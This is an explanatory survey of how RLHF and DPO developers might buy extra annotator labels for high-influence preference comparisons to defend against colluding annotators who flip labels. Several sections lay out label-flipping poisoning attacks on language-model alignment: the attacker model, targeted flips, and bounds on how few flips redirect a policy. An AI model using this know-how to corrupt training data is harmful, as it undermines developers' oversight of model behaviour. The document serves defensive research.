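# Allocating redundant annotations to high-influence preference queries

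## What does it mean to buy extra labels for some preference comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant method for shaping a language model's behaviour with human judgments. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, including harmful text, and developers then use people's opinions of its answers to steer it towards better ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. First, annotators judge the model's outputs. Second, if several annotators judged the same output, the developer combines their answers. Third, the developer fits a separate reward model, which scores any output by how well annotators would like it. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

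The second step often doesn't happen because only one person labels each item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a preference dataset in which most items have a single labeler. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, searched for datasets that keep several people's answers to the same item and found them scarce. Buying extra labels means paying for the second step on some items and leaving the rest with one answer each.

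### From a comparison to a trained model

In a preference comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses, then says which response is better. That choice is called a label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second response. A label flip would record the Zuma answer as the winner.

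Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers may know little about the annotators who make these choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the Community Alignment dataset had 3,603 annotators across five countries, all hired through a data-labeling platform.

To learn from labels, a developer needs some theory of how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

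$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With a gap of zero, either response is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. If honest annotators behave this way, the formula also determines their honest accuracy, p, which is the probability that an honest annotator labels a given comparison correctly. On a near-tie, where the two responses are almost equally good, p is close to one half.

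Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. This process doesn't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones, so a flipped label counts as evidence that the worse response deserves the higher score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. In ordinary RLHF, the developer maximises reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference model (usually the model as it stood before this stage). The best policy for that objective has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale. One can turn this round and write the reward in terms of the policy, as β times the log of the ratio between the new probability and the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences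 between responses to the same prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the language model π:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the response labeled the winner and y_l is the loser. Training makes y_w more likely relative to y_l. A label flip swaps the two, so the same training step makes the worse response more likely relative to the better one.

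### When the learner chooses what to ask

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have tried active selection, in which the learner picks the comparisons that people label. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that samples a large batch of prompts, has the current model generate a pair of responses to each, ranks the pairs by some measure of usefulness, sends the top-ranked pairs for labeling, and fine-tunes the model on the labeled pairs. The loop repeats until the budget runs out.

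What makes a comparison useful? For a reward model that is linear in its features, Liu and colleagues give the standard statistical answer, the Fisher information, which measures how much a label narrows down the model's parameters. It equals

$$q(1-q)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

where q is the predicted probability that the first response wins and Δφ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The factor q(1−q) is 0.25 when the outcome is a toss-up and under 0.05 when the model is 95% sure. So an informative comparison has an uncertain outcome and two responses that differ a lot in the features the model uses.

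Both properties are a problem if the label is false. A large feature difference gives the label a lot of influence, whether it is right or wrong; the flip-impact score, which estimates a comparison's influence before anyone labels it, relies on the same quantity. And if the model's uncertainty is justified, honest annotators will often err there too, so a deliberate flip looks like an ordinary mistake. *ActiveDPO*, a selection method by Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), gives lower scores to comparisons that resemble ones it has already chosen. That avoids paying twice for the same information, but it probably also leaves fewer similar comparisons in the training set to contradict a false label.

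In practice, selection is only loosely linked to influence. Lin and colleagues' ranking is not a ranking by influence, because they rescale every gradient to the same length before scoring. They do this because longer responses tend to produce smaller gradients, so the raw score would favour short responses.

It is also unclear how much active selection helps. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a method that beat its baselines on a public dataset from Anthropic, averaged over 50 runs. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no gain over random choice when training with DPO on freshly generated responses, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, AI judges supplied the labels, and they tested only one selection rule. It picks unpredictable prompts and then, among those, the pairs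 whose responses the model already scores furthest apart, which is nearly the opposite of choosing pairs with uncertain outcomes. The result is a reason not to assume large gains, but it is much weaker evidence against the Fisher-information criterion.

A developer can buy extra labels however this argument is resolved, because some comparisons have more influence than others even in a randomly drawn dataset. The developer can have every comparison labeled once and use influence only to choose which ones more people should label.

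### Why a label can be wrong

The simplest kind of bad label is a careless error, as when a tired annotator misreads a response or hits the wrong button. Different people make these mistakes more or less independently, which is when asking more people works best.

Random clicking is worse, since the annotator has stopped reading. On a two-way comparison, someone who clicks at random is still right half the time, as is someone who always picks the left-hand response, provided the platform shuffles the order. Real spammers seem closer to the second type. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied two datasets of ratings and survey answers whose creators had marked 15% and 19% of participants as spammers. Most of these participants answered in patterns similar to everyone else's, and the few who stood out gave unusually fixed answers. Common filters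 often removed honest dissenters instead of spammers. A developer can also include gold comparisons, whose correct label it already trusts, and check who gets them right.

Annotators often disagree honestly, so being in the minority is poor evidence of dishonesty. Jha analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Ties inflate that number, because one expert may call a tie where the other names a winner. A stricter count uses only the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowd still named opposite winners in 9.2% of these, even though they are the easier comparisons.

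Some of this disagreement may have no right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates label noise from preference ambiguity, where one reader likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that some annotators have no preference to report, make one up on the spot, or read "helpful" as "informative" where a colleague reads it as "emotionally supportive". If nobody has a view on a question, extra labels only add noise. In one of their tests, on ratings of harm, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

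Redundancy is a defence for tasks where each comparison has a correct label, and whether it has one depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, and in the second when the fact is objective, there is a correct label, even if it is sometimes hard to see, so outvoting a mistaken annotator makes sense. It makes much less sense for representatives, because the minority's view is part of what the developer wanted to know. Annotators for Community Alignment were told to go by personal opinion alone, so a defence that treats dissent as error would be a poor fit for that dataset.

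Coordinated false labeling differs from all of these because the errors agree, which matters for redundancy. Five annotators clicking at random will usually split, but five colluders give the same wrong answer on the same comparison, which looks like a consensus to anyone counting votes.

### The attacker

The attacker is a minority of the annotator pool, a fraction α called the colluder share. Colluders control only their own labels. They do not write prompts or responses, alter anyone else's answers, or choose which comparisons they receive. They know one another and can agree on a plan. They may also know which comparisons matter most. This is plausible because influence estimates need no labels, and someone with a similar model could roughly guess which comparisons have high influence. One person running 20 accounts counts as 20 colluders.

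Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, call a malicious annotator who can change only labels "arguably the most realistic scenario". But their mathematical attacker sees the whole labeled dataset and can flip any label in it, which makes it much stronger than the attacker described here, a colluder who must wait for the right comparison to turn up. How often such colluders get into real annotation workforces is unknown. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), on attacks against image generators, calls adversary access to the workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact", and that access is also an assumption here.

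A developer could try to handle flipped labels without buying more. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the comparisons whose reversal would do the most damage, or give them less weight. This limits what an attacker can achieve, but the model also learns less from the honest labels on those comparisons. Another option is to find labels that the trained model contradicts and correct them, which *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does with some success when 10–30% of labels are flipped. However, its theory guarantees recovery only where the margin between the responses exceeds a scale of log n, for n comparisons. The paper presents this as a limit on what any method can recover from one annotation per comparison, so closer comparisons would need more labels. For 100,000 comparisons, log n is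 about 11.5. Ignoring constants and treating this as a Bradley–Terry score gap, an honest annotator would err about once in 100,000 labels at that margin.

### The scheme and a running example

Adaptive redundancy, in the form considered here, has four steps.

1. Score every comparison for influence, before labeling.
2. Assign one annotator to each ordinary comparison and several to each high-influence one.
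3. Aggregate the labels on each comparison into a single label or a probability, by majority vote or with a latent-truth model such as Dawid and Skene's, which infers the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together.
4. Train the reward model, or run DPO, on the result.

No published experiment appears to have run all four steps against colluding preference annotators, so the illustration here is a worked example with invented figures.

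| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100,000 |
| Annotators | 200 |
| Colluders among them | 20 (α = 0.10) |
| High-influence comparisons, five labels each | 5,000 |
| Other comparisons, one label each | 95,000 |
| Total labels | 120,000 |
| Labels per annotator | 600 |

The scheme buys 20,000 labels beyond the 100,000 needed to label every comparison once. Software assigns the work to annotators at random, without regard to influence, and five different people label each high-influence comparison. Everyone does the same amount of work, though real workloads are less even. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

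Every comparison in the example has a correct label. The 180 honest annotators make mistakes independently and all have the same accuracy p on any given comparison. The example doesn't fix p, which can be near 1 on an obvious comparison and near one half on a near-tie. The colluders know which 5,000 comparisons have high influence and give the wrong label whenever they receive one. They may label the other 95,000 honestly, which makes them look reliable without weakening their attack. The example also assumes that the influence scores picked the right 5,000 comparisons, which may be its most optimistic assumption.

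## Which comparisons matter most if their labels are wrong?

The running example assumes that a developer can pick out the 5,000 comparisons whose labels matter most. To do that before paying for any labels, the developer needs a measure that depends only on the prompt and the two responses. Such a measure exists for a simplified version of DPO and can be derived in a few lines.

### How far one flip moves the gradient

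Training adjusts a model's parameters θ in small steps. Each step moves them opposite to the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Each comparison contributes its own gradient, and flipping its label changes that contribution.

The change is easiest to calculate for a log-linear policy. Such a policy has a fixed list of features ψ(x, y) for each prompt and response, usually computed by an existing language model, and it gives each response a probability proportional to exp(ψ(x, y)·θ). Training changes only the weights θ. For comparison i, write v_i for the winner's features minus the loser's. Put this policy into the DPO loss and the normalising constants cancel, leaving

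$$\ell_i = -\log\sigma(z_i), \qquad z_i = \beta(\theta\cdot v_i - b_i)$$

where b_i is a fixed number, the log of the ratio between the reference model's probabilities for the winner and the loser. The gradient is

$$g_i = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(z_i))\,v_i$$

Now reverse the label. Both v_i and b_i change sign, so z_i becomes −z_i, and the gradient becomes βσ(z_i)v_i. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

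$$g_i^{\text{flip}} - g_i = \beta\,\sigma(z_i)\,v_i + \beta\,(1-\sigma(z_i))\,v_i = \beta v_i$$

The two σ factors add up to one, so θ drops out, and the shift is the same at every point in training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, used this identity to analyse attacks. In their later paper on defences, Yang and colleagues took the length of the shift as the flip-impact score:

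$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

Swapping winner and loser turns v_i into −v_i, which has the same length, so the score is the same whichever response wins. The defence in the paper relies on this property because the defender already has labels but can't trust them. A collector can use the same property to rank comparisons before anyone labels them. Once the features exist, the ranking takes one pass through the data and a sort.

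### Two comparisons in numbers

In an invented example, β = 1 and the model has only two features. Comparison A is between two polite refusals with slightly different wording, whose features are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The difference is (0.2, −0.2), so the score is 0.28. In comparison B, one response refuses and the other complies, with features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The difference is (−0.2, 1.4), so the score is 1.41. Flipping the label on B shifts the gradient five times as far as flipping the label on A.

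Suppose the model assigns an 88% chance to B's correct response winning. A correct label then contributes a gradient of length 0.12 × 1.41 = 0.17, since the model has little left to learn from it. A flipped label contributes 0.88 × 1.41 = 1.24 in the opposite direction, so the two gradients differ by 1.41. If the model assigned a 50% chance instead, each label would contribute about 0.71 and the difference would still be 1.41, so by this measure the model's confidence does not reduce the effect of a flip.

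The score's usefulness depends on the features used to compute it. In the defence paper's main experiment, 35,256 of 160,000 training pairs had a score of exactly zero. The features came from a small text-embedding model that read at most 256 tokens of prompt and response together, so a long prompt probably left no room for either response. A language model that read the full text would still learn from the labels on those pairs, but a collector who ranked by this score would give them the lowest priority for a second annotation.

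### Influence functions

The flip-impact score measures a change in the gradient. What a developer cares about is the trained model, and there is an older tool for getting from one to the other. An influence function estimates how fast some quantity f, such as the loss on a validation set, changes as one training comparison gains weight:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(i) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*)$$

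Here θ* is the fitted model's parameters, and ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the comparison's loss at θ*. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how strongly the whole dataset constrains the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions that few other comparisons constrain. The factor ∇f gives the effect on f, the quantity the developer has chosen to monitor.

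These calculations require a fitted model, a chosen target and the comparison's own label. In the log-linear case, the label isn't needed to estimate the size of a flip's effect. Replacing ∇ℓ_i with the flip's gradient shift gives an estimated effect on f of −(β/N)∇fᵀH⁻¹v_i, where N is the number of comparisons. A developer still needs a preliminary model to compute H and a target to compute ∇f. The flip-impact score is a cruder version that ignores the target and treats every direction as equally well constrained.

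Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the full formula to human preference labels. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a reward model on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. They then estimated each label's influence on the loss over 2,629 validation comparisons in which the preferred response was short and helpful. These estimates ranked a flipped label as more harmful than an unflipped one about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for detectors based on model uncertainty or on distance from the validation data.

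They also tried it on the original data, without planted flips. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful-looking labels to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. But they judged 38 of the flagged labels to be right and 15 to be ties, so it makes more sense to ask another person about a flagged label than to reverse it automatically, which would spoil almost as many correct labels as it fixed wrong ones.

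The validation set is a weak point. When Min and colleagues took it from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. Someone also has to label it, and colluders in the same annotator pool could corrupt both the validation set and the data it is used to check. The computation is also slow, taking about 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons even with compressed gradients. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cut its data to about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, and dropped the text being summarized, to fit a very small compute budget.

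### Uncertainty and D-optimal design

Uncertainty sampling picks the comparisons where the model's predicted win probability q is closest to one half. It ignores v_i, the only quantity the flip-impact score uses. It would skip comparison B once the model was confident about it, even though flipping that label would still shift the gradient by the same amount.

D-optimal design is closer to what a developer needs. It adds up the Fisher information of a whole set of comparisons and picks the set whose total has the largest determinant, which means that the labels pin down the parameters in every direction at once. With two features, two comparisons that point the same way give a determinant of zero, while two at right angles give a positive one. If M is the information already collected, adding comparison i multiplies the determinant by

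$$1 + q_i(1-q_i)\,v_i^{\top} M^{-1} v_i$$

A comparison scores higher when v_i is long, as it does under the flip-impact score, but its score rises most when v_i points in a direction the other data do not cover. The other labels contradict a false label least in those directions, and the flip-impact score does not account for this.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and two classical design methods performed best. One of the eight drops q(1−q) and uses only feature differences, so it needs no predictions from a preference model. The benchmark measured how efficiently a reward model learns from labels, not resistance to false labels.

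| Measure | What it uses | Fitted preference model? | Chosen target? | The comparison's own label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-impact score | Length of the feature difference | No | No | No |
| Influence function | Gradient, curvature and effect on a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model uncertainty | Predicted win probability | Yes | No | No |
| D-optimal design | Feature differences across a set, weighted by q(1−q) | Yes | No | No |

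### An experiment with 48,000 flips

In their defence paper, Yang and colleagues tested the flip-impact score as the basis of a defence. They took 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset built from Reddit, and flipped 30% of the labels. They describe this as a severe stress test, and it is far more labels than the colluders in the running example could flip. They then measured the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean labels and the policy trained on attacked ones, over 100 candidate responses to each of 5,000 held-out prompts. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It measures distance from the clean policy, so it doesn't measure whether the responses got worse.

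The Trim-K defence deletes the K highest-scoring pairs, with K set to 48,000 here. Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weight, from about 9% for the highest-scoring pair up to nearly full weight at the cutoff. Some runs also used regularization, a penalty for moving the parameters far from the reference model.

| Which labels the attacker flipped | No defence | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K | Regularization only | Trim-K with regularization |
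|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Highest-scoring pairs | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| Chosen to reach a target policy | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.130 | 0.118 |

With no defence, flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs did nearly four times as much damage as flipping the same number at random. This is decent evidence that the score identifies comparisons that matter.

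The drop from 0.155 to 0.018 is less impressive than it looks because the attacker and defender used the same ranking and the same K, so Trim-K deleted exactly the flipped labels. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, since trimming a clean dataset by the same amount also gives 0.018.

The targeted attack, a harder test than random flips, aimed to move the policy as far from its starting point as honest training would, but in the opposite direction. Trimming alone left the policy further from the clean one than no defence did. Adding trimming to regularization helped a little, reducing the distance by 9.3%, from 0.1296 to 0.1176. Two existing methods designed for shifts in the data distribution did better, at 0.103 and 0.107. A method that corrects for random label noise did best against random flips, at 0.010, but its distance was 1.079 under the targeted attack. It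 assumes that flips are independent of one another, which is not true of the targeted attack's coordinated flips.

### Influence has a direction as well as a size

Trimming did so badly because a targeted attacker may flip many comparisons that each shift the gradient moderately and leave alone those that shift it most. Each flip shifts the gradient by a vector, and the attacker needs the sum of these vectors to point in a particular direction. A flip of length 1.4 at right angles to that direction contributes nothing towards it, while five flips of length 0.3 that point straight along it contribute 1.5. Two large flips in opposite directions cancel out.

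In the experiment, 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs (42%) were among the 48,000 with the highest scores, compared with the 30% expected by chance. The attacker favored high-scoring pairs but did not depend on them. Even if a developer had sent all of the top 48,000 to extra annotators and recovered every correct label, 27,768 flips would have remained, accounting for about 41% of the attack's summed score. The running example checks only the top 5%, and the overlap there would almost certainly be smaller.

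The score still helps against such an attacker. When Yang and colleagues instead deleted the same number of pairs at random and kept the regularization, the policy ended up further from the clean one in all ten trials. A developer who fears a specific outcome can do better by choosing a target f for that outcome and ranking comparisons by the flip version of the influence function, which accounts for direction, but this relies on guessing what the attacker wants.

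### Deleting a comparison or checking it

The defence paper splits a defence's total error into two parts: the bias that the defence would introduce on clean data, and the effect of the flips that survive it. For Trim-K, let δ be the largest score among the pairs that remain. If the attacker made at most K flips, the surviving ones can shift the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

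because there are at most K of them, each moves the summed gradient by at most δ, and N−K pairs are left. The bound holds for any choice of flips, including one made with full knowledge of the defence. Its weakness is the other part of the error. Deleting pairs changes the average gradient even when every label is honest, and by more when the deleted pairs have high scores.

High-score pairs are expensive to lose. On clean data, deleting the top-scoring 30% moved the policy further from the clean one than deleting a random 30% (both with regularization). At attack sizes closer to what a minority of annotators could achieve, deletion hardly pays. In a smaller test with 6,000 pairs and 10% of labels flipped by the targeted attacker, the divergence was 0.035 with no defence, 0.042 with trimming, and 0.034 with trimming and regularization. (These figures compare only two responses per prompt,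 so they don't line up with the table above.)

Checking a high-score comparison, unlike deleting it, keeps its information and adds no deletion bias. If extra annotators always recover the correct label on the top m comparisons, and up to K flips remain elsewhere, the average gradient moves by at most K times the next-highest score, divided by N. If colluders outvote the honest annotators on a checked comparison, that comparison's score divided by N is added to the bound, so the benefit of checking depends on the voting thresholds in a later section.

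This bound falls quickly only if the scores do. In the running example, suppose every comparison gets one label and the colluders flip all of theirs, a tenth of the dataset. The largest shift they could expect to cause is a tenth of the summed score of all comparisons, divided by N. Perfectly checking the 5,000 highest-scoring comparisons reduces that shift only by their share of the summed score. If those comparisons score three times the average, their share is 15%, and the colluders keep 85% of their potential effect.

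To use that 85%, though, they have to flip about 9,500 labels across ordinary comparisons, whereas 500 flips would have covered their share of the top 5,000. An annotator who gives the wrong answer everywhere is much easier to catch with gold comparisons than one who flips only a few labels. Much of the benefit of checking high-influence comparisons may be that it prevents the attack that is harder to detect.

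### How few flips can redirect a model?

There is a simple lower bound. Take the parameters the attacker wants, and compute the summed gradient of the clean loss there. Its length G measures how strongly the honest data resist that outcome. If features have length at most 1, a feature difference has length at most 2, so one flip can cancel at most 2β of the gradient. As Yang and colleagues show in the attack paper, an exact attack therefore needs at least

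$$\frac{G}{2\beta}$$

flips. With β = 1 and G = 1,000, that is 500. More honest data raise G roughly in proportion, so an attacker can't count on a fixed number of flips sufficing as a dataset grows. A target close to the honest outcome usually has a small G and is cheaper to reach.

The bound assumes that every flip is as long as possible and points directly at the target, but real flips point in different directions. A hundred flips of length 1 have a total length of 100 if they are all aligned, and 10 if they are all at right angles to each other. The attack paper uses this to derive conditions, any one of which guarantees that no set of K flips can reach a given target. If none of the conditions holds, an attack may or may not exist.

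Attackers may also be able to produce the reward model they want with fewer flipped labels. Kusaka and colleagues point out that a linear reward model with n fixed features depends on the labels only through n weighted sums, so any two sets of flips that change those sums equally produce the same model. When comparisons far outnumber features, there are many such sets. Their theory idealises the attack by letting the attacker adjust the probability of a label smoothly, whereas a single label can only be right or wrong. The result is still a problem for any scheme that protects a few comparisons, because an attacker may be able to replace a protected comparison with several unprotected ones. Colluders who can label only the comparisons the software assigns them are much less able to do this.

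Kusaka and colleagues recount that earlier experiments by two other groups had found RLHF vulnerable to label flips and the available defences of limited use. Yang and colleagues' defence paper gives the most informative numbers, from a targeted attack on 6,000 pairs with different budgets. Flipping 5% of labels left 67% of the required gradient shift unmatched. That gap fell to 49% with 10% of labels flipped, 24% with 20%, and 10% with 30%, and two other datasets gave similar figures. The attacker could pick any label in the dataset, although a better search might have found stronger sets of flips. Flipping a tenth of the labels falls well short for a goal as ambitious as reversing what the model learned. These percentages don't apply to narrower goals, which need a smaller shift.

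The attack paper reports a search that recovered 7 label flips among 50 pairs, which substantially changed the resulting policy. The researchers had built the target from those same 7 flips, so a 7-flip solution existed by design. The test shows that the search works, but not that 7 flips would reach a target chosen for other reasons.

### When the policy is not log-linear

Real language models change their internal features as they train. The flip identity survives in a weaker form. For any differentiable policy, a flip shifts the DPO gradient by

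$$\beta\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

Reversing the label still changes only the sign, so a collector can still compute the score before labeling. But the shift now depends on θ, so a ranking made at the start of training may become outdated. The proofs of the robustness bounds also don't apply here, because they require a convex loss. The same distinction applies to reward models. Yang and colleagues find that the shift is constant when the reward is linear in fixed features.

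The defence paper includes one preliminary test, on a network with 272 trainable parameters on top of frozen features. The top 30% of a ranking made at initialization contained 40.9% of the targeted flips, almost the same as in the log-linear case. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps raised this to between 41.5% and 45.8%, depending on the defence, and brought the policy slightly closer to the clean one. The ranking seems to have drifted only a little, but this network is far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters.

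On a full-size model, the score would also need a gradient for each response, which reintroduces the bias against long responses that ActiveDPO corrects by rescaling. Ranking by raw gradient differences would probably send too few comparisons of long responses to extra annotators, but rescaling every gradient to the same norm would remove the differences in size that the score is supposed to measure.

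## How does an adaptive scheme decide where the next label goes?

In the running example, the developer fixes the number of labels for each comparison before anyone answers. The developer could instead buy labels in stages and use the answers so far to decide what to buy next. If three annotators agree about one comparison but split two to one on another, a fourth label is probably more useful on the second.

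Researchers developed the main methods for ordinary classification, in which a label assigns an item, such as a photo or a web page, to a class. The methods also apply to preference comparisons, where the classes are "first response better" and "second response better". Their performance there is less certain, because none of the experiments described below used preference labels for a language model.

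### Repeating labels where the current ones are doubtful

In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared strategies for choosing which items to label again. They hid the known answers in 12 classification datasets and simulated annotators who gave the right class with probability 0.6. Every item started with three labels, and each strategy then selected items one at a time to receive two more. As the labels accumulated, the researchers trained classifiers on them and measured accuracy on held-out items.

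One adaptive scheme sends more labels to items whose existing labels conflict, as measured by entropy, which is highest when the labels split evenly. In the long run, it produced worse labels than the round-robin baseline, which gives the next label to whichever item has the fewest. When annotators are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 labels one way and 400 the other has a practically certain answer, but its entropy is still high, so the scheme keeps adding labels to it. Meanwhile, the first three annotators all give the same wrong answer on 6.4% of items, and the scheme never returns to those items because their labels agree.

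A better score, label uncertainty, takes the number of labels into account. Suppose an item has a labels for its leading class and b for the other. Let θ be the unknown frequency with which annotators choose the leading class on this item, and start by treating every value of θ as equally likely. The score is the probability, given the labels, that θ is really below one half:

$$S_{\text{label}} = P(\theta < \tfrac12), \qquad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(a+1,\; b+1)$$

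A 2–1 split scores 0.31, a single label scores 0.25, three matching labels score 0.06, and five score 0.016. The item with a 600–400 split scores less than one in a billion, so it stops receiving labels.

*Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010), a longer version of the study, refined the score to account for one class being rarer than the other. If only 10% of items are positive, an item with two positive labels and one negative is still more likely to be negative. The refinement helped on unbalanced datasets and made little difference on balanced ones. Preference comparisons are balanced if the platform shuffles the order of the responses, so the simpler score should be enough.

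The model-uncertainty strategy trains ten models on all the labels so far and averages their predictions for each item. The closer the average is to one half, the higher the item's score, regardless of how many labels the item has. The last strategy multiplies the two uncertainty scores and takes the square root, so an item needs both kinds of uncertainty to rank highly.

| Strategy | Average accuracy | Datasets where it beat round-robin |
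|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 73.7% | – |
| Label uncertainty | 76.4% | 12 of 12 |
| Model uncertainty | 78.8% | 10 of 12 |
| Both combined | 79.5% | 12 of 12 |

These results are for very noisy annotators. When the simulated annotators were right 80% of the time, the combination still produced the best labels, but model uncertainty alone no longer beat round-robin. The annotators also made mistakes independently, and all items were equally hard. Sheng and colleagues expected real annotators to make correlated errors and left that case to future work, so the experiment is evidence about honest mistakes but not collusion.

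Ipeirotis and colleagues found that model uncertainty worked well because mislabeled items tended to have higher uncertainty scores than correctly labeled ones. A wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar items, which makes the models' predictions less certain in that region. The strategy was much less effective when the researchers scored each item with models that had not trained on it, or with models trained on perfect labels.

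This mechanism needs similar items with correct labels. If a comparison has few of them and its only label is false, a reward model will probably learn the false label and predict it with high confidence.

### Scoring a label by what it would change

All of these scores measure how likely the current label is to be wrong, but not how much a wrong label would change the trained model. Lin, Mausam and Weld, in *Re-Active Learning* (2016), proposed impact sampling, which does measure this. Their learner can also choose at each step between relabeling an old item and labeling a new one, a choice that for a developer depends mostly on cost.

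Active learning usually requests a label for the item on which the model's prediction is most uncertain. This can fail when items can be labeled more than once. If the item already has several labels, another one usually leaves the majority label unchanged, so the model doesn't change and the item remains the most uncertain. The learner can then keep requesting labels for it indefinitely while other items get none.

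Impact sampling avoids the loop by asking what a new label could do. For each candidate item, it works as follows:

1. Train a model on the current labels.
2. Add an imaginary label for one class, retrain, and record the fraction of predictions that change across a sample of items.
3. Do the same with an imaginary label for the other class.
4. Combine the two fractions into a score. The candidate with the highest score gets the next real label.

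Two adjustments made the method work better. First, the optimistic version uses the larger fraction from step 4 instead of weighting each fraction by how likely its label is, because a model trained on noisy labels is often badly wrong about those likelihoods. The second adjustment is for items whose labels already agree. If an item has two labels for one class and none for the other, a single new label can't change the majority, so the item would score zero even if both labels were wrong. The method therefore calculates the effect of reversing the majority and divides it by the number of labels needed to do so. Reversing a 2–0 lead takes three labels, so an item whose reversal would change 6% of predictions scores 2%.

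The undivided effect is the change in the trained model if the item's label were reversed, which is very close to influence as defined here. Dividing it by the number of labels gives a measure of influence per label bought.

In simulations with 90 features and annotators who were right 75% of the time, the best version of impact sampling clearly beat every alternative across 250 random datasets. With 10 features, all the methods did about equally well. Results on real human labels were mixed. Impact sampling did significantly better than the alternatives on 2,000 sentences, each labeled by ten crowdworkers who judged whether it stated where someone was born. On volunteers' labels for 3,937 galaxy images, the improvement was not statistically significant.

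It was also slow, taking over seven hours to choose 1,000 labels in the sentence test, even though the model was only a logistic regression and the method considered just seven candidates at a time. That is about 26 seconds per label, which Lin and colleagues thought was about as long as a person would need to answer. Retraining a language model twice per candidate is infeasible, which leaves the flip-impact score and influence functions as ways to estimate the same thing with less computation.

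### ActiveLab

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, avoid retraining for each candidate. In every round, their method estimates a consensus label for each item that has labels, trains a classifier on those, and scores every item. It then buys one new label for each of the lowest-scoring items. With two classes, the score of a labeled item is a weighted average of support for its consensus label:

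$$s = \frac{w_M\,c + \bar w\cdot\tfrac12 + \sum_j w_j\,a_j}{w_M + \bar w + \sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is the probability the classifier assigns to the consensus label. The prediction for each item comes from copies of the classifier that weren't trained on that item, so the item's labels don't affect it. For each annotator j who labeled the item, a_j is P if the annotator chose the consensus label and 1−P otherwise, where P is the average agreement rate between annotators. The weight w_j is higher for annotators who agree more with others on shared items, and w_M is higher when the classifier matches the consensus more often. The middle term, whose weight w̄ is the average annotator weight, moves the score towards one half when an item has few labels. For an item with no labels, the sum over annotators is zero and c is the classifier's highest class probability.

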